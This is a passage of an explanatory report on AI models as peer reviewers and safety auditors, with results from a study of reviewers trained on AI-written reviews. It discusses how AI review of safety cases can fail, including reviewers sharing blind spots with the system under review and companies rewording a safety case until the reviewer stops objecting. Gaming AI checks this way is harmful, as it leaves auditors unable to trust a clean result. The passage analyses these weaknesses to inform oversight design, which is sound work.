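AI reviewers may become more alike if developers train them on published reviews that other AI systems wrote. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They trained it on reviews from the ICLR conference and had it review papers from 2024. They then trained four successors on mixtures of official and AI-written reviews, and each successor reviewed the same 2,000 papers.

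| | Trained on official reviews only | Trained on AI-written reviews only |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reviews giving a score of 3 | 20.1% | 11.2% |
| Reviews giving a score of 6 | 33.4% | 40.0% |
| Average difference in content between reviews of the same paper | 0.159 | 0.142 |
| Recommendations that matched the official ones | 74.6% | 72.5% |

Reviews of the same paper became about 11% more similar, but their recommendations matched the official ones slightly less often. An organiser who checked only the reviews' consistency would have thought the reviewer had improved. The loss of low scores would be especially worrying in a safety review, where a panel mainly needs to identify weak cases.

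The effect may be reversible. Ho and colleagues took two successor models, one trained partly on AI-written reviews and one trained only on official reviews, and trained both again on official reviews alone. The two models' reviews of the same paper then varied by nearly the same amount. However, some of the official reviews may also have been AI-written, and larger models may respond differently.

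### AI reviewers for safety cases and audits

None of these studies tested AI reviewers on safety papers, audit reports or safety cases for frontier AI models. The work on assurance cases, which included part of a self-driving system, comes closest. Ho and colleagues don't report separate results for ICLR's AI safety papers. The earlier ICLR trial tested AI feedback to human reviewers, not AI verdicts on papers.

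AI reviewers could still solve some practical problems for auditors. One AI system could read every company's report and apply the same instructions to each, which human auditors rarely have time to do. It could also run on a computer without an internet connection, as in Thorne's experiment, so a company could get an additional review without showing its secrets to more people. However, an offline review would be limited to models that can run locally, which may not be the strongest available.

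A risk specific to AI safety is that training may give the reviewer the same blind spots for dangerous behaviour as the system under review, particularly if both come from the same developer. Kim and colleagues' results offer only indirect evidence about this. When GPT-5.4 judged criticisms by GPT-5.2, it matched the scientists more often on correctness than it did for AI criticisms in general (90% against 85%), but less often on significance (53% against 59%). The Claude and Gemini judges showed different mixtures of gains and losses. Using a reviewer from another developer seems sensible, but it may not remove the problem, because agreement between models from different companies is also high.

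An AI reviewer is more useful for finding objections than for approving a safety case. A human can check a specific objection against the evidence, so a false one only wastes some time. If an AI system finds no flaw, a human has nothing specific to check, and agreement from two more AI systems adds little reassurance.

Companies can also use the same cheap tools before they submit anything. Kim and colleagues offer their reviewer as a free service for improving papers before submission. A company could likewise revise a safety case until the AI reviewer had no more objections. This might fix real problems, but it might also just change the wording that triggered the objections. If an auditor then used the same AI reviewer, a clean result would be little evidence that the system was safe.
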